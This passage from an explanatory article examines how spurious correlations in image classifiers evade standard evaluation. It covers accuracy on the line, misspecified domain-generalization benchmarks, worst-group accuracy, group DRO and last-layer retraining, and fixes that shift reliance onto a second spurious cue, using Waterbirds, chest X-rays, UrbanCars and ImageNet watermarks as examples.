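An obvious remedy is to test the model on data from another source, such as a different hospital. Researchers call data from the original source in-distribution and data from the new one out-of-distribution. They often find that the same models do well on both. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Accuracy on the Line* for many models on variants of two standard photograph collections, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs. Baek, Jiang and colleagues note in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that this pattern is useful for choosing models, because the model that scores better in-distribution will probably score better out-of-distribution too.

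The name "accuracy on the line" comes from plotting each model as a point, with its two accuracies as coordinates. The points lie near a straight line after a transformation that stretches out differences close to 0% and 100%. Formally, there are numbers *a* and ε such that every model *f* in the collection satisfies

|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(*f*)) − *a* · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(*f*))| ≤ ε

Here acc_ID and acc_OOD are the accuracies on familiar and new data, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and ε limits how far a model can be from the line. If *a* is positive, the line slopes upwards.

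The line would slope upwards if the new data contained the same spurious correlation as the familiar data. Many researchers took the slope as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, because if they were common, the models that exploited them most would do well on familiar data and badly elsewhere. But these models would also do well on new data that shared the correlation. In the bird example, the classifier that always followed the background scored 95% and the one that ignored it scored 80%. In a new region where backgrounds match labels on 90% of images, they would score 90% and 80%, so a developer who used that region as a check would choose the flawed classifier.

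The same doubt applies to an influential result from 2020. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed of seven datasets, each with data from several sources. They compared nine training algorithms, using three ways of choosing the final model. Researchers had designed many such algorithms specifically to do well on new sources, yet carefully tuned standard training matched the best results. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) still described most existing algorithms as no better than simple baselines on recent benchmarks. The special algorithms may not work, or some of them may reduce reliance on spurious features without scoring higher on these tests.

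*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues for the second explanation. A benchmark is misspecified in this sense if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the new data. Such a benchmark may be a fair test of other kinds of robustness, but it can't show whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

Three of the same researchers, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), show in an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, that a test is well-specified, and so reliable, when the spurious correlation reverses in the new data or its signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough. This ratio is roughly how clearly the feature indicates the label compared with how much it varies at random. In the bird example, "far enough" means below the 80% threshold found earlier.

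Most leading benchmarks appear to fail this condition. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that researchers found accuracy on the line in many of the image datasets they checked from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection built around real-world shifts. The DomainBed datasets with this pattern include PACS, where the new data are sketches, and Terra Incognita, where they come from a wildlife camera at a new location. Colored MNIST, described below, meets the condition when its test set reverses the correlation. The researchers suggest looking for more real examples in natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can abruptly change how features and outcomes are related.

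An upward line suggests that a benchmark may be misspecified, but doesn't prove it. According to the paper, accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions for a good test hold. But the slope also depends on which models are compared. If the models differ mainly in core skill and rely on the background equally, the more skilled ones will do better on every test, even one that reverses the correlation. The line is therefore weak evidence about the test unless the models differ in how much they rely on the background.

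### Finding the examples where the line breaks down

A dataset with an upward line may still contain many examples on which the better models do worse. The chest X-ray result described earlier came from a search method called OODSelect, which Salaudeen and colleagues applied to seven test sets.

They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each familiar source and recorded which examples in the new data each model got right. Let *z*ᵢⱼ be 1 if model *i* is right on example *j* and 0 if it is wrong, and let *s*ⱼ be 1 if the subset includes example *j* and 0 if not. The accuracy of model *i* on the subset is then

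Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σⱼ *s*ⱼ

For a chosen subset size *S*, the researchers look for the values of *s* that minimize the correlation between this accuracy and the models' familiar accuracy. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so they let each *s*ⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and adjust all the values gradually, with a penalty when their sum differs from *S*. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation below −0.3.

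| Test set | All new examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs of objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (drawings and photographs) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

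With so many possible subsets, a search could find a negative correlation that reflects only the quirks of the models used, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlations on models they had kept out of the search. In a stricter check, the two sets of models came from different architecture families. The effect changed in strength, but their conclusions held.

The method seems to do more than collect hard or mislabelled examples. When the researchers instead picked the examples that models most often got wrong, accuracy on those examples had almost no correlation with accuracy on familiar data. We would expect this if all models fail on such examples for reasons unrelated to how well they do on familiar data. The correlation was negative for the method's examples, which means that whatever made models better on familiar data tended to make them worse on those examples. Reliance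 on a spurious feature would have that effect.

The subsets do not show which feature is responsible. In Terra Incognita, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the images left out looked more like the training data, with bobcats centred in the frame in daylight. For chest X-rays, the clearest clue was a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, but its prevalence was 68% in the subset and 61% in the full set, which seems a small difference to explain such a strong reversal. The researchers also asked AI models how the subsets differed from the rest, and the answers were inconsistent.

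These results are evidence against treating data from a new hospital as a sufficient check. A fix could raise average accuracy on all 71,433 X-rays while making the model worse on a large share of them. But the subset sizes varied widely, and in PACS the reversal appeared in only a few hundred images, so some upward lines may be mostly harmless.

### Weakening a correlation and reversing it

Colored MNIST is a small artificial dataset built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes the task as deciding whether a digit is between 0 and 4 or between 5 and 9, with the digit's colour as the spurious feature. Researchers can set the correlation between colour and label to any strength. In the version in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the researchers also flip some of the labels at random, so even a model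 that reads every shape perfectly gets some answers wrong.

If a quarter of the labels are flipped, a rule that uses only shape scores 75% whatever the colours are, while the score of a rule that uses only colour depends on how colour relates to the label in the test set.

| Share of test images where colour matches the label | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% |
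| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 75% |

Weakening the match from 90% to 80% lowers the colour rule's accuracy by ten points, but it still beats the shape rule. At 50%, colour doesn't help predict the class, and the shape rule is 25 points more accurate. At 10%, the colour that used to indicate one class now usually indicates the other, so the colour rule does far worse than guessing.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows the same pattern in trained models. It uses three versions of Colored MNIST. Colour correlates strongly with the label in the same direction in two versions, and the correlation is reversed in the third. The baseline algorithms kept high accuracy on the first two and did poorly on the third. Summary figures such as the median can hide that poor result. If colour matches the label in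 90%, 80% and 10% of images in the three versions, a rule based only on colour has a median accuracy of 80%, higher than the 75% for a rule based only on shape.

A reversed test is also more sensitive than a balanced one to slight reliance on colour. A classifier that follows colour on a tenth of the images and shape on the rest scores 2.5 points lower than the shape rule on a balanced test and 6.5 points lower on the reversed one.

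Testing the same model at many correlation strengths is even more informative. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) describes a classifier trained with a strong correlation and tested at 21 settings, from complete agreement between colour and label to complete disagreement. With standard training, performance got steadily worse as the test moved away from the training correlation. A model that ignored colour would produce a flat line. In the two-route model, the slope of accuracy against *r* equals the reliance *w*, so it shows how much reliance is left, provided the digits are equally easy to read at every setting.

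A model can score well on a reversed test by relying on the reversed correlation. The method that *Beyond Invariance* proposes does something like this deliberately. It uses a batch of 64 or 512 unlabelled test images to estimate how labels and colours go together in the new data, then adjusts its predictions to match. Its performance is high at both extremes, where colour is informative, and falls to the level of a model that ignores colour only at the balanced setting. This is a strength if the goal is accurate prediction, but the high score on reversed data would be misleading to someone checking whether the model still uses colour.

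Developers could produce the same result by accident if they train on data from the test source. Suppose a model for detecting collapsed lungs has learned to rely on chest drains, and it fails at a hospital that takes most of its scans before treatment. The developers add scans from that hospital to the training data, and accuracy there rises to 95%. The model may have learned to recognise collapsed lungs, or it may have learned another feature that correlates with the diagnosis at that hospital. More test scans from the same hospital can't show which it learned, because they would also contain any such correlation.

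### Breaking the correlation with familiar content

A new hospital may have different scanners and patients, so a model could do worse there without relying on any spurious feature. *OoD Bench Quantifying and Understanding Two Dimensions of Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) separates diversity shift, which brings in new kinds of data, from shifts that change a spurious correlation. Many benchmarks contain mostly diversity shift, while Colored MNIST is a standard example of a changed correlation.

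Testing on unfamiliar data does not replace testing on data where the spurious correlation is broken. As a comparison for OODSelect, Salaudeen and colleagues used a separate image model to pick the new examples least like the training data. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data often still did better on these examples, and the method consistently missed the negative correlations between the two accuracies that OODSelect found.

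The cleanest way to test whether a model relies on backgrounds is to keep the same backgrounds but change which labels they go with. Waterbirds does this with the evenly split validation and test sets described earlier, which later work such as *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) also uses. Both kinds of background appear in the training data, and the conflicting combinations do too, though less often. If accuracy falls when the pairing changes, unfamiliar backgrounds are therefore an unlikely explanation.

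Developers can make such a test set by collecting conflicting examples or by editing images. Collecting them is slow when the correlation is strong. If a conflicting group makes up 1% of the data, as in Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets, developers need to draw about 40,000 images at random to find 400 from that group. Giving extra weight to the few conflicting images they already have would balance the average, but the result for that group would still depend on only those few images.

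Developers can instead edit the images. They cut each object out of its picture, pool the backgrounds, and give each object a background from the pool regardless of the object's label, so that the background no longer predicts the answer. Each new image keeps the label of its object. Backgrounds are fairly easy to swap, but a chest drain or a person's gender is much harder to move from one image to another.

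Pasting objects onto new backgrounds can leave visible edges or make a bird an impossible size, which might lower accuracy by itself. Developers can check for this by making a second set in which every object gets a different background of its original kind, such as a duck moved from one lake to another. Both sets have the same editing damage, but only the shuffled set breaks the correlation between object and background. If the model scores 90% with matching backgrounds and 70% with shuffled ones, the 20-point difference is much better evidence that it relies on the background than a drop from its score on the original photographs.

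## What accuracy on the worst group does and does not show

Developers who have labelled the spurious feature can get some of this evidence without editing any images, by scoring each group separately. Let *A*(*g*) be the share of correct answers on group *g*. With *k* groups, the usual measures are:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest *A*(*g*)

average group accuracy = (1/*k*) Σ *A*(*g*)

group gap = *A*(aligned) − *A*(conflicting)

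Average group accuracy counts every group equally, however few images it has. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) still rejects it as a measure because half of the average comes from aligned groups, where a model can do well by using the spurious correlation. A classifier that used only the background would have an average group accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

In the two-route model, the background always gives the right answer on aligned examples and the wrong one on conflicting examples. Accuracy is therefore (1 − *w*)*c* + *w* on aligned examples and (1 − *w*)*c* on conflicting ones. If core skill *c* is the same on both, the difference between the two accuracies is exactly *w*.

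| Classifier | *w* | *c* | Aligned | Conflicting (worst group) | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 0.5 | 0.80 | 90% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Better core skill, same reliance | 0.5 | 0.95 | 97.5% | 47.5% | 0.5 |
| No reliance | 0 | 0.80 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Better core skill raises worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points without changing reliance. The gap between groups doesn't change either, so it is the better guide to reliance here. But a classifier that guesses at random has a gap of zero, so the gap should be reported with the accuracies used to calculate it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports accuracy on aligned examples alongside worst-group accuracy, to check that a correction does not needlessly change answers that were already right.

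### Groups that differ in difficulty

The gap equals *w* only if the groups are equally hard. If core skill is *c*ₐ on aligned examples and *c*₀ on conflicting ones, then

gap = *w* + (1 − *w*)(*c*ₐ − *c*₀)

A classifier that ignores the background but recognises 90% of the aligned birds and 70% of the conflicting ones has a gap of 20 points. A difference in difficulty between the groups can also hide reliance on the background. With *w* = 0.1, *c*ₐ = 0.8 and *c*₀ = 0.9, the accuracies are 82% and 81%, a gap of only one point.

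A low worst-group score reveals little about its cause, as an experiment on Waterbirds shows. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) compares a network trained on the ordinary images with one trained on the same birds against plain grey. On ordinary test images, their worst-group accuracies were 73.8% and 75.2%, respectively. The second network saw no backgrounds in its Waterbirds training, so it can't have learned from that training to associate water with waterbirds. Unfamiliar clutter around the bird probably caused many of its errors. The network may also have kept some associations from its earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

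The two-route model also leaves out how networks blend features. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for each class on Waterbirds is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird's evidence for the right class is normally distributed across images, with mean *m* and standard deviation 1. The background adds 1 on aligned images and subtracts 1 on conflicting ones, and the classifier is right when the total is positive.

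| Average evidence from the bird, *m* | Aligned | Conflicting | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| 2 | 100% | 84% | 16 |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 2 |

The background shifts the score by the same amount in every row, but it decides fewer answers as the evidence from the bird gets stronger. A better network could therefore raise worst-group accuracy from 50% to 98% and nearly close the gap without changing that shift. On blurred photographs, where *m* might drop back to 1, the background would again decide 48% of the answers. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives a similar result for idealised data, in which worst-group error depends on both a spurious term and a core term.

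### Training on the worst group's loss

Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds to test group DRO, which minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

max over *g* of [average loss on the training examples in *g*]

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, rescales the weights to add up to one, and updates the network in proportion to them. The 56 waterbirds on land can then count for as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

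With ordinary settings, group DRO did not help on the CelebA hair-colour task, where the smallest group was 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. It reached 100% accuracy on every training group but 41.1% on the worst test group, the same as standard training. The network had memorised its few conflicting examples, and with every group's training loss near zero, the method had almost no loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues got it to work by preventing a perfect fit to the training data, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.7%, against 37.8% for standard training with the same penalty.

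Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, used such memorisation to find conflicting examples without group labels. A fixed perturbation of the input changes a trained network's answer far more often on examples it has memorised than on examples that follow its general rule. Using the examples found this way to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

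### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, changes much less of the network. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of features,

score(*x*) = Σ *v*ⱼ*z*ⱼ(*x*) + *b*

where the earlier layers produce the features *z*ⱼ. DFR trains the whole network in the standard way, freezes the earlier layers, throws away the weights *v*ⱼ and *b*, and fits new ones on a small group-balanced dataset, where the fit should favour features that respond to the bird. A penalty pushes many of the weights to exactly zero.

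This can work only if standard training has already produced good bird features, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that it had. When they trained a network on data in which the background always matched the bird, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on images of birds on a grey background. The network could recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on its predictions.

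The table gives the main results from the two papers, each with its own baseline from standard training. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (2019) | 63.7% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| Group DRO (2019) | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
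| Standard training (2022) | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| DFR (2022) | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Both methods lowered average accuracy, so a developer who judged them by an ordinary held-out score would have rejected them.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, later matched the best specialised methods by subsampling or reweighting the data so that classes or groups were equal. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether group DRO learns better features or only weights them better. They applied DFR to both standard and group DRO networks, so that each would have a good last layer. On Waterbirds, the standard network's worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the group DRO network's went from 90.6% to about 90%,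 which shows that nearly all of group DRO's advantage had come from how the last layer weighted the features.

The same study shows how much better recognition of the core feature can by itself raise worst-group accuracy. With a larger network pretrained on more images, standard training followed by DFR reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. A ResNet-50 pretrained without any Waterbirds training images still reached 88.2% after the researchers fitted a last layer. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, removed pretraining, and group DRO, DFR and simple group balancing all fell to about 51% on the worst group. Guessing would score about the same, so these networks may have failed mainly because they could not recognise the birds.

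A method's success on one dataset is also a weak guide to its success on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on others.

### A spurious feature that stays in the representation

DFR does not change the earlier layers, so they keep whatever information they encoded about the background. Izmailov and colleagues measured this by training a linear classifier to predict the background from the features of a network trained in the standard way. The classifier was correct about 91% of the time even in its worst group.

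A network can encode a feature without relying on it, because information that the last layer ignores has no effect on the answer. A small group gap can therefore occur whether or not the feature is encoded. *Correct-N-Contrast* proves that if a network represents images of the same class similarly whatever their spurious feature, the loss on the class's worst group can exceed its average loss only by a limited amount, which also depends on group size. The converse doesn't follow. With DFR, the gap is small although the background is easy to read off from the network's features. Later refitting the last layer on skewed data could bring the reliance back, since the network's original last layer used the same features.

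DFR can also fail to separate the features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. To create the missing group, the researchers pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

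| Group | Standard training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch (aligned) | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch (aligned) | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Benign, no patch (conflicting) | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, with patch (conflicting) | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before the fix, and by that definition accuracy rose by 21 points. But a different group was worst after the fix. By the usual definition, which takes whichever group is worst at the time, worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

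Even that gain seems to have little to do with the patches. The gap between average accuracy on the two aligned groups and on the two conflicting groups was 2.5 points before the fix and 2.6 after it. The training data had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, and the original network classified too many lesions as benign. Retraining on balanced data probably just made it more likely to answer "malignant".

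The retrained network also did 13 points better on malignant lesions with a pasted patch than on those without one, though a network that ignores patches should do equally well on both. Perhaps the new last layer had learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since the pasted ones appeared only on malignant lesions. Le and colleagues found separate evidence that the network still used patches in heatmaps of individual neurons, though they caution that the heatmaps may be inaccurate. Some of the neurons DFR kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Reweighting the last layer cannot separate these two responses within a neuron.

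The opposite problem can occur too. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer. They got higher worst-group accuracy by retraining on features from every layer.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Finding the worst group requires knowing which groups matter. The chest-drain case began with a dataset that had no labels for drains. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes, noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, and then labelled the drains in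 the test set. Of the patients with a pneumothorax, 80% had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, close to the figures that Murali and colleagues later reported.

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) points out that these drain labels cover only patients who have a pneumothorax. Nobody could therefore measure accuracy on patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, the group in which reliance on drains would cause false alarms. Without that measurement, it is hard to rule out the alternative raised earlier, that patients with drains simply tend to have larger collapses.

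Olesen and colleagues also used CheXpert, another X-ray collection, because its drain labels include patients without a pneumothorax. Their network was more confident that a patient had a pneumothorax when a drain was visible, both in patients who had a pneumothorax and in those who didn't. A larger collapse can't explain the higher confidence in patients who had no collapse, so this result is better evidence of reliance on drains than the difference in AUC.

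The researchers also explained why earlier studies had found that such networks detect pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. In CheXpert, 23.0% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. When the researchers equalised the share of drains between the sexes in the test set, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant. A developer who had grouped patients only by sex would have found a real gap but could easily have attributed it to the wrong feature. Some causes may not appear in any record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes this point about properties of the image signal that clinical logs leave out.

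Training on an incomplete list of groups can hurt the groups it omits. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that any population divided into two or more groups contains at least one group that is risky to leave out. If that group is omitted, group DRO can produce a model with a higher loss on it than standard training would, unless standard training already does as well as group DRO on the remaining groups. The proof does not show that most omissions do harm.

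Rough group labels can be good enough when they are close to the right feature. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with lipstick in place of gender, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Accuracy on the true worst group was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) matched the worst-group accuracy of full labelling with group labels for only 993 of 182,637 CelebA images. Both results depend on someone having suspected that the model relied on gender, or something close to it.

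### Small groups and tuning

Worst-group accuracy is often measured on few images. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so if the true accuracy on them is 90%, the standard error is 2.6 points. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues report a standard error of 2.3 points for group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, so DFR's 88.3% is not meaningfully worse.

Taking the lowest group score also biases the estimate downwards. If a classifier is right 90% of the time on each of four groups, and each group has 100 test images, the lowest of the four scores will be about 87% on average. A fix that has made accuracy equal across the groups can therefore look less effective than it is.

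Tuning biases worst-group accuracy upwards. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, standard training with augmented images scored 74.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds when it ran to the end, and 80.1% when they used worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop, which suggests how much the choice of model can contribute. A fresh test set would correct for lucky choices, but if it has the same groups, it can't show whether the tuning made the model worse on other groups.

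### What a high score establishes

Worst-group accuracy does show roughly how low accuracy could fall if the proportions of the groups changed, which ordinary held-out accuracy can't. Accuracy on new data with the same groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest of them. The DFR network, with a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, should be right at least about that often however the birds and backgrounds are paired, as long as the images within each group stay similar. The network with standard training averaged 98.1%, but its accuracy could drop to 74.9% if the mix changed.

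A high score also limits how often the spurious feature can decide the answer. In the two-route model, accuracy on conflicting examples is (1 − *w*)*c*, and *c* can't exceed 1, so *w* is at most one minus the worst-group accuracy. For the DFR network, the background therefore decides at most about 7% of answers on such images, compared with up to 25% before the fix. This limit holds even if the groups are not equally hard, but it is loose when core skill is low. The classifier with no reliance on the spurious feature scores 80%, which would also be compatible with a *w* of 0.2.

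## Fixes that move the failure somewhere else

A high worst-group score limits how much the model can be relying on the feature that defines the groups, but not how much it relies on other features. A fix can shift the model's reliance to a second spurious feature that nobody has labelled, as with the photographer's signature described earlier.

Suppose a classifier follows spurious feature A on 40% of inputs and spurious feature B on 10%. On the other 50% it uses the core feature and is right 90% of the time. The developers know about A and have balanced the test set for it, so answers based on A are right half the time. They don't know about B, which agrees with the label on 95% of test examples. Accuracy is then

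0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 74.5%

Suppose a fix stops the classifier from using A, but the classifier then uses B whenever it would have used A. Accuracy rises to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 92.5%, although the classifier uses the core feature only as often as before. Where B misleads, accuracy falls from 65% to 45%. The table compares this with a real fix, which makes the classifier use the core feature in place of A.

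| | Before | A's share goes to B | A's share goes to the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test balanced for A | 74.5% | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy, grouped by A | 54.5% | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Group gap for A, in points | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy where B misleads | 65% | 45% | 81% |
| Accuracy where A and B both mislead | 45% | 45% | 81% |

The developers can measure only the first three rows. By these, the fix that moves the problem looks two points better than the real fix, because B is right more often than the classifier's reading of the core feature.

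### Two spurious features in one dataset

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested whether real fixes behave like this. They built UrbanCars, a dataset of pictures, each showing a car in the centre, a background and another object to the car's right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and the country objects are farm animals.

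The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the 8,000 training images. The two cues are independent given the type of car, so both match in 90.25% of images, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%, which is 20 images. The validation and test sets are balanced for both cues.

Li and colleagues calculate ordinary accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data. They report how far accuracy falls below that figure on three sets of images: those where only the background misleads (the background gap), those where only the object misleads (the object gap), and those where both do. The table gives these gaps in points for standard training and for group DRO. "Labels" means the cues whose values the developers know. Standard training uses the labels only to help decide when to stop.

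| Labels | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Gap where both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Standard training | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | Standard training | 97.6% | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
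| Both | Group DRO | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With background labels alone, group DRO cut the background gap by about ten points but more than doubled the object gap. With object labels alone, it cut the object gap but widened the background gap. Other methods that use labels had the same problem to different degrees. With only object labels, subsampling, which discards images until all groups are the same size, raised the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points, while DFR raised it to 19.1.

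Li and colleagues argue that worst-group accuracy is a poor measure here because it covers only images where both cues mislead. In their results, group DRO with background labels raised accuracy on those images from 29.3% to 39.5%, but lowered it from 86.5% to 69.1% on images where only the object misleads. The second group is 19 times as common as the first in the training data. At those frequencies, group DRO caused more errors on images with a misleading cue than it prevented.

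Using labels for both cues reduced all three gaps but lowered ordinary accuracy by six points, and the method had only 20 training images in which both cues misled. Subsampling would have left about 80 images in total, and its ordinary accuracy was 71.1%. The shortage gets worse quickly as cues are added. If three independent cues each matched the label 95% of the time, we would expect all three to mislead in only one image in 8,000.

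Some methods that widened a gap were never meant to fix a particular feature. CutMix, commonly used to raise ordinary accuracy, pastes a patch of one training image into another. On UrbanCars it reduced the object gap from 11.2 to 4.8 points but raised the background gap from 15.3 to 45.0. Li and colleagues also count much smaller changes as evidence of the pattern. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image, raised the object gap from 11.2 to 12.1, which is too little to mean much.

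### A watermark that means "carton"

Li and colleagues placed the cues in UrbanCars deliberately, but they also found a spurious feature in ImageNet that had gone unnoticed. Many training images in the "carton" category have a Chinese watermark across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton images in the validation set has this watermark. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified 48% of these validation images correctly, compared with 76% across all 1,000 categories.

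To test for reliance on the watermark, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a translucent Chinese watermark on every image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. CLIP models, which learn from at least hundreds of millions of captioned web images, still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. They also found watermarked cartons in LAION, the web collection used to train some CLIP models.

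The gain on cartons is better evidence than the overall fall. The watermark raised the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" by only 7.6 percentage points, so much of the 26.7-point fall probably has another cause, such as the text covering part of the object.

The researchers then retrained ResNet-50's last layer on altered copies of the training images (augmentations), with each type of alteration aimed at one spurious feature. One added random watermarks, another repainted images in other artistic styles to make texture less informative, and a third swapped backgrounds. They measured reliance on texture by the drop in accuracy on repainted images, and reliance on background by the drop when an object's background came from a random category instead of the object's own.

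| Last layer trained with | Ordinary accuracy | Fall with watermark | Gain on cartons | Fall with new texture | Fall with random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermarks | 76.3% | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| New textures | 75.9% | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| New backgrounds | 76.0% | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 23.4 | 38 | 68.5 | 5.9 |

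Each targeted augmentation helped with its own feature. Li and colleagues conclude that the texture and background augmentations also increased reliance on the watermark, and they point out that repainting an image can leave the watermark as visible as before or more so. The evidence for this increase is weak. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per category, so a rise from 30 to 36 points on cartons amounts to only three photographs. The fall in accuracy across all categories barely changed, and with new backgrounds it shrank slightly. The UrbanCars results support the pattern much better.

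The ImageNet results show more clearly that held-out accuracy can fail to track reliance on a flaw. The watermark augmentation removed more than three quarters of the accuracy drop on watermarked images but changed ordinary accuracy by at most 0.1 points. In a separate comparison of larger networks, ordinary accuracy and reliance on backgrounds both rose. A network called SWAG, pretrained on 3.6 billion images, scored 81.9% with a retrained last layer, compared with 81.1% for standard training on the same architecture. With random backgrounds, SWAG's accuracy fell by 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for standard training.

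### Why the failure moves

With only background labels, group DRO has four groups, and in each the object still agrees with the car about 95% of the time. A classifier that used only the object would therefore do well on all four, and the method does not discourage it. Once the background stops being useful, training can still reduce the loss by giving more weight to any other feature that predicts the label. Khani and Liang also found that removing one spurious feature can make a model more susceptible to others.

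Li and colleagues used a validation set balanced for both cues to decide when to stop training, even when the method had labels for only one. Developers who don't know about the second cue would probably use a validation set that isn't balanced for it, so they might get a larger shift than the one in the table.

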